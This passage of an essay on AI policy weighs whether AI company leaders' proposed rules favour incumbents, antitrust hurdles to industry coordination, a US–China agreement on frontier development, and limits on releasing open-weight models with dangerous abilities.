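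Karpf's objection is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them, because someone who stands to gain from them can still be right about the danger. Each rule can be judged by which companies it would hurt. A waiting period before using a new model for research would most hurt the company with the best model. A licence that only the largest companies can afford would protect them from new competitors. Rules could avoid this by applying only to training runs above a certain size, so a new company wouldn't face them until it was large.

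Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives those companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would be better, since the companies would not have to reach an agreement.

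Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and companies can clearly let evaluators in or share warnings about accidents without one. They need the government most for an agreement on how fast each of them may go.

### What about everyone outside the agreement?

An agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. RAND estimates that they have 89% of the world's AI computing power between them, and most advanced chips depend on American technology. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks other countries would follow if these two committed. MIRI's treaty would press other countries to join by keeping advanced chips from those that refused.

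An agreement between governments would not stop criminals from using the open-weight models they already have, but it could limit how much more dangerous their next models are. Open models improve mainly because developers train better ones and publish the weights, and most of the leading developers doing this are Chinese or American. If frontier development slowed, hospitals and software companies would have more time to fix each weakness before attackers got a stronger model.

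For this to work, the agreement would have to cover publishing weights as well as training. China may resist, because open models have helped its companies win users around the world despite their shortage of chips. Some American developers publish weights too, and many researchers depend on open models. A rule that blocked the release only of models with a proven dangerous ability, such as giving strong help with biological weapons, would still allow most open models and be easier for both countries to accept.
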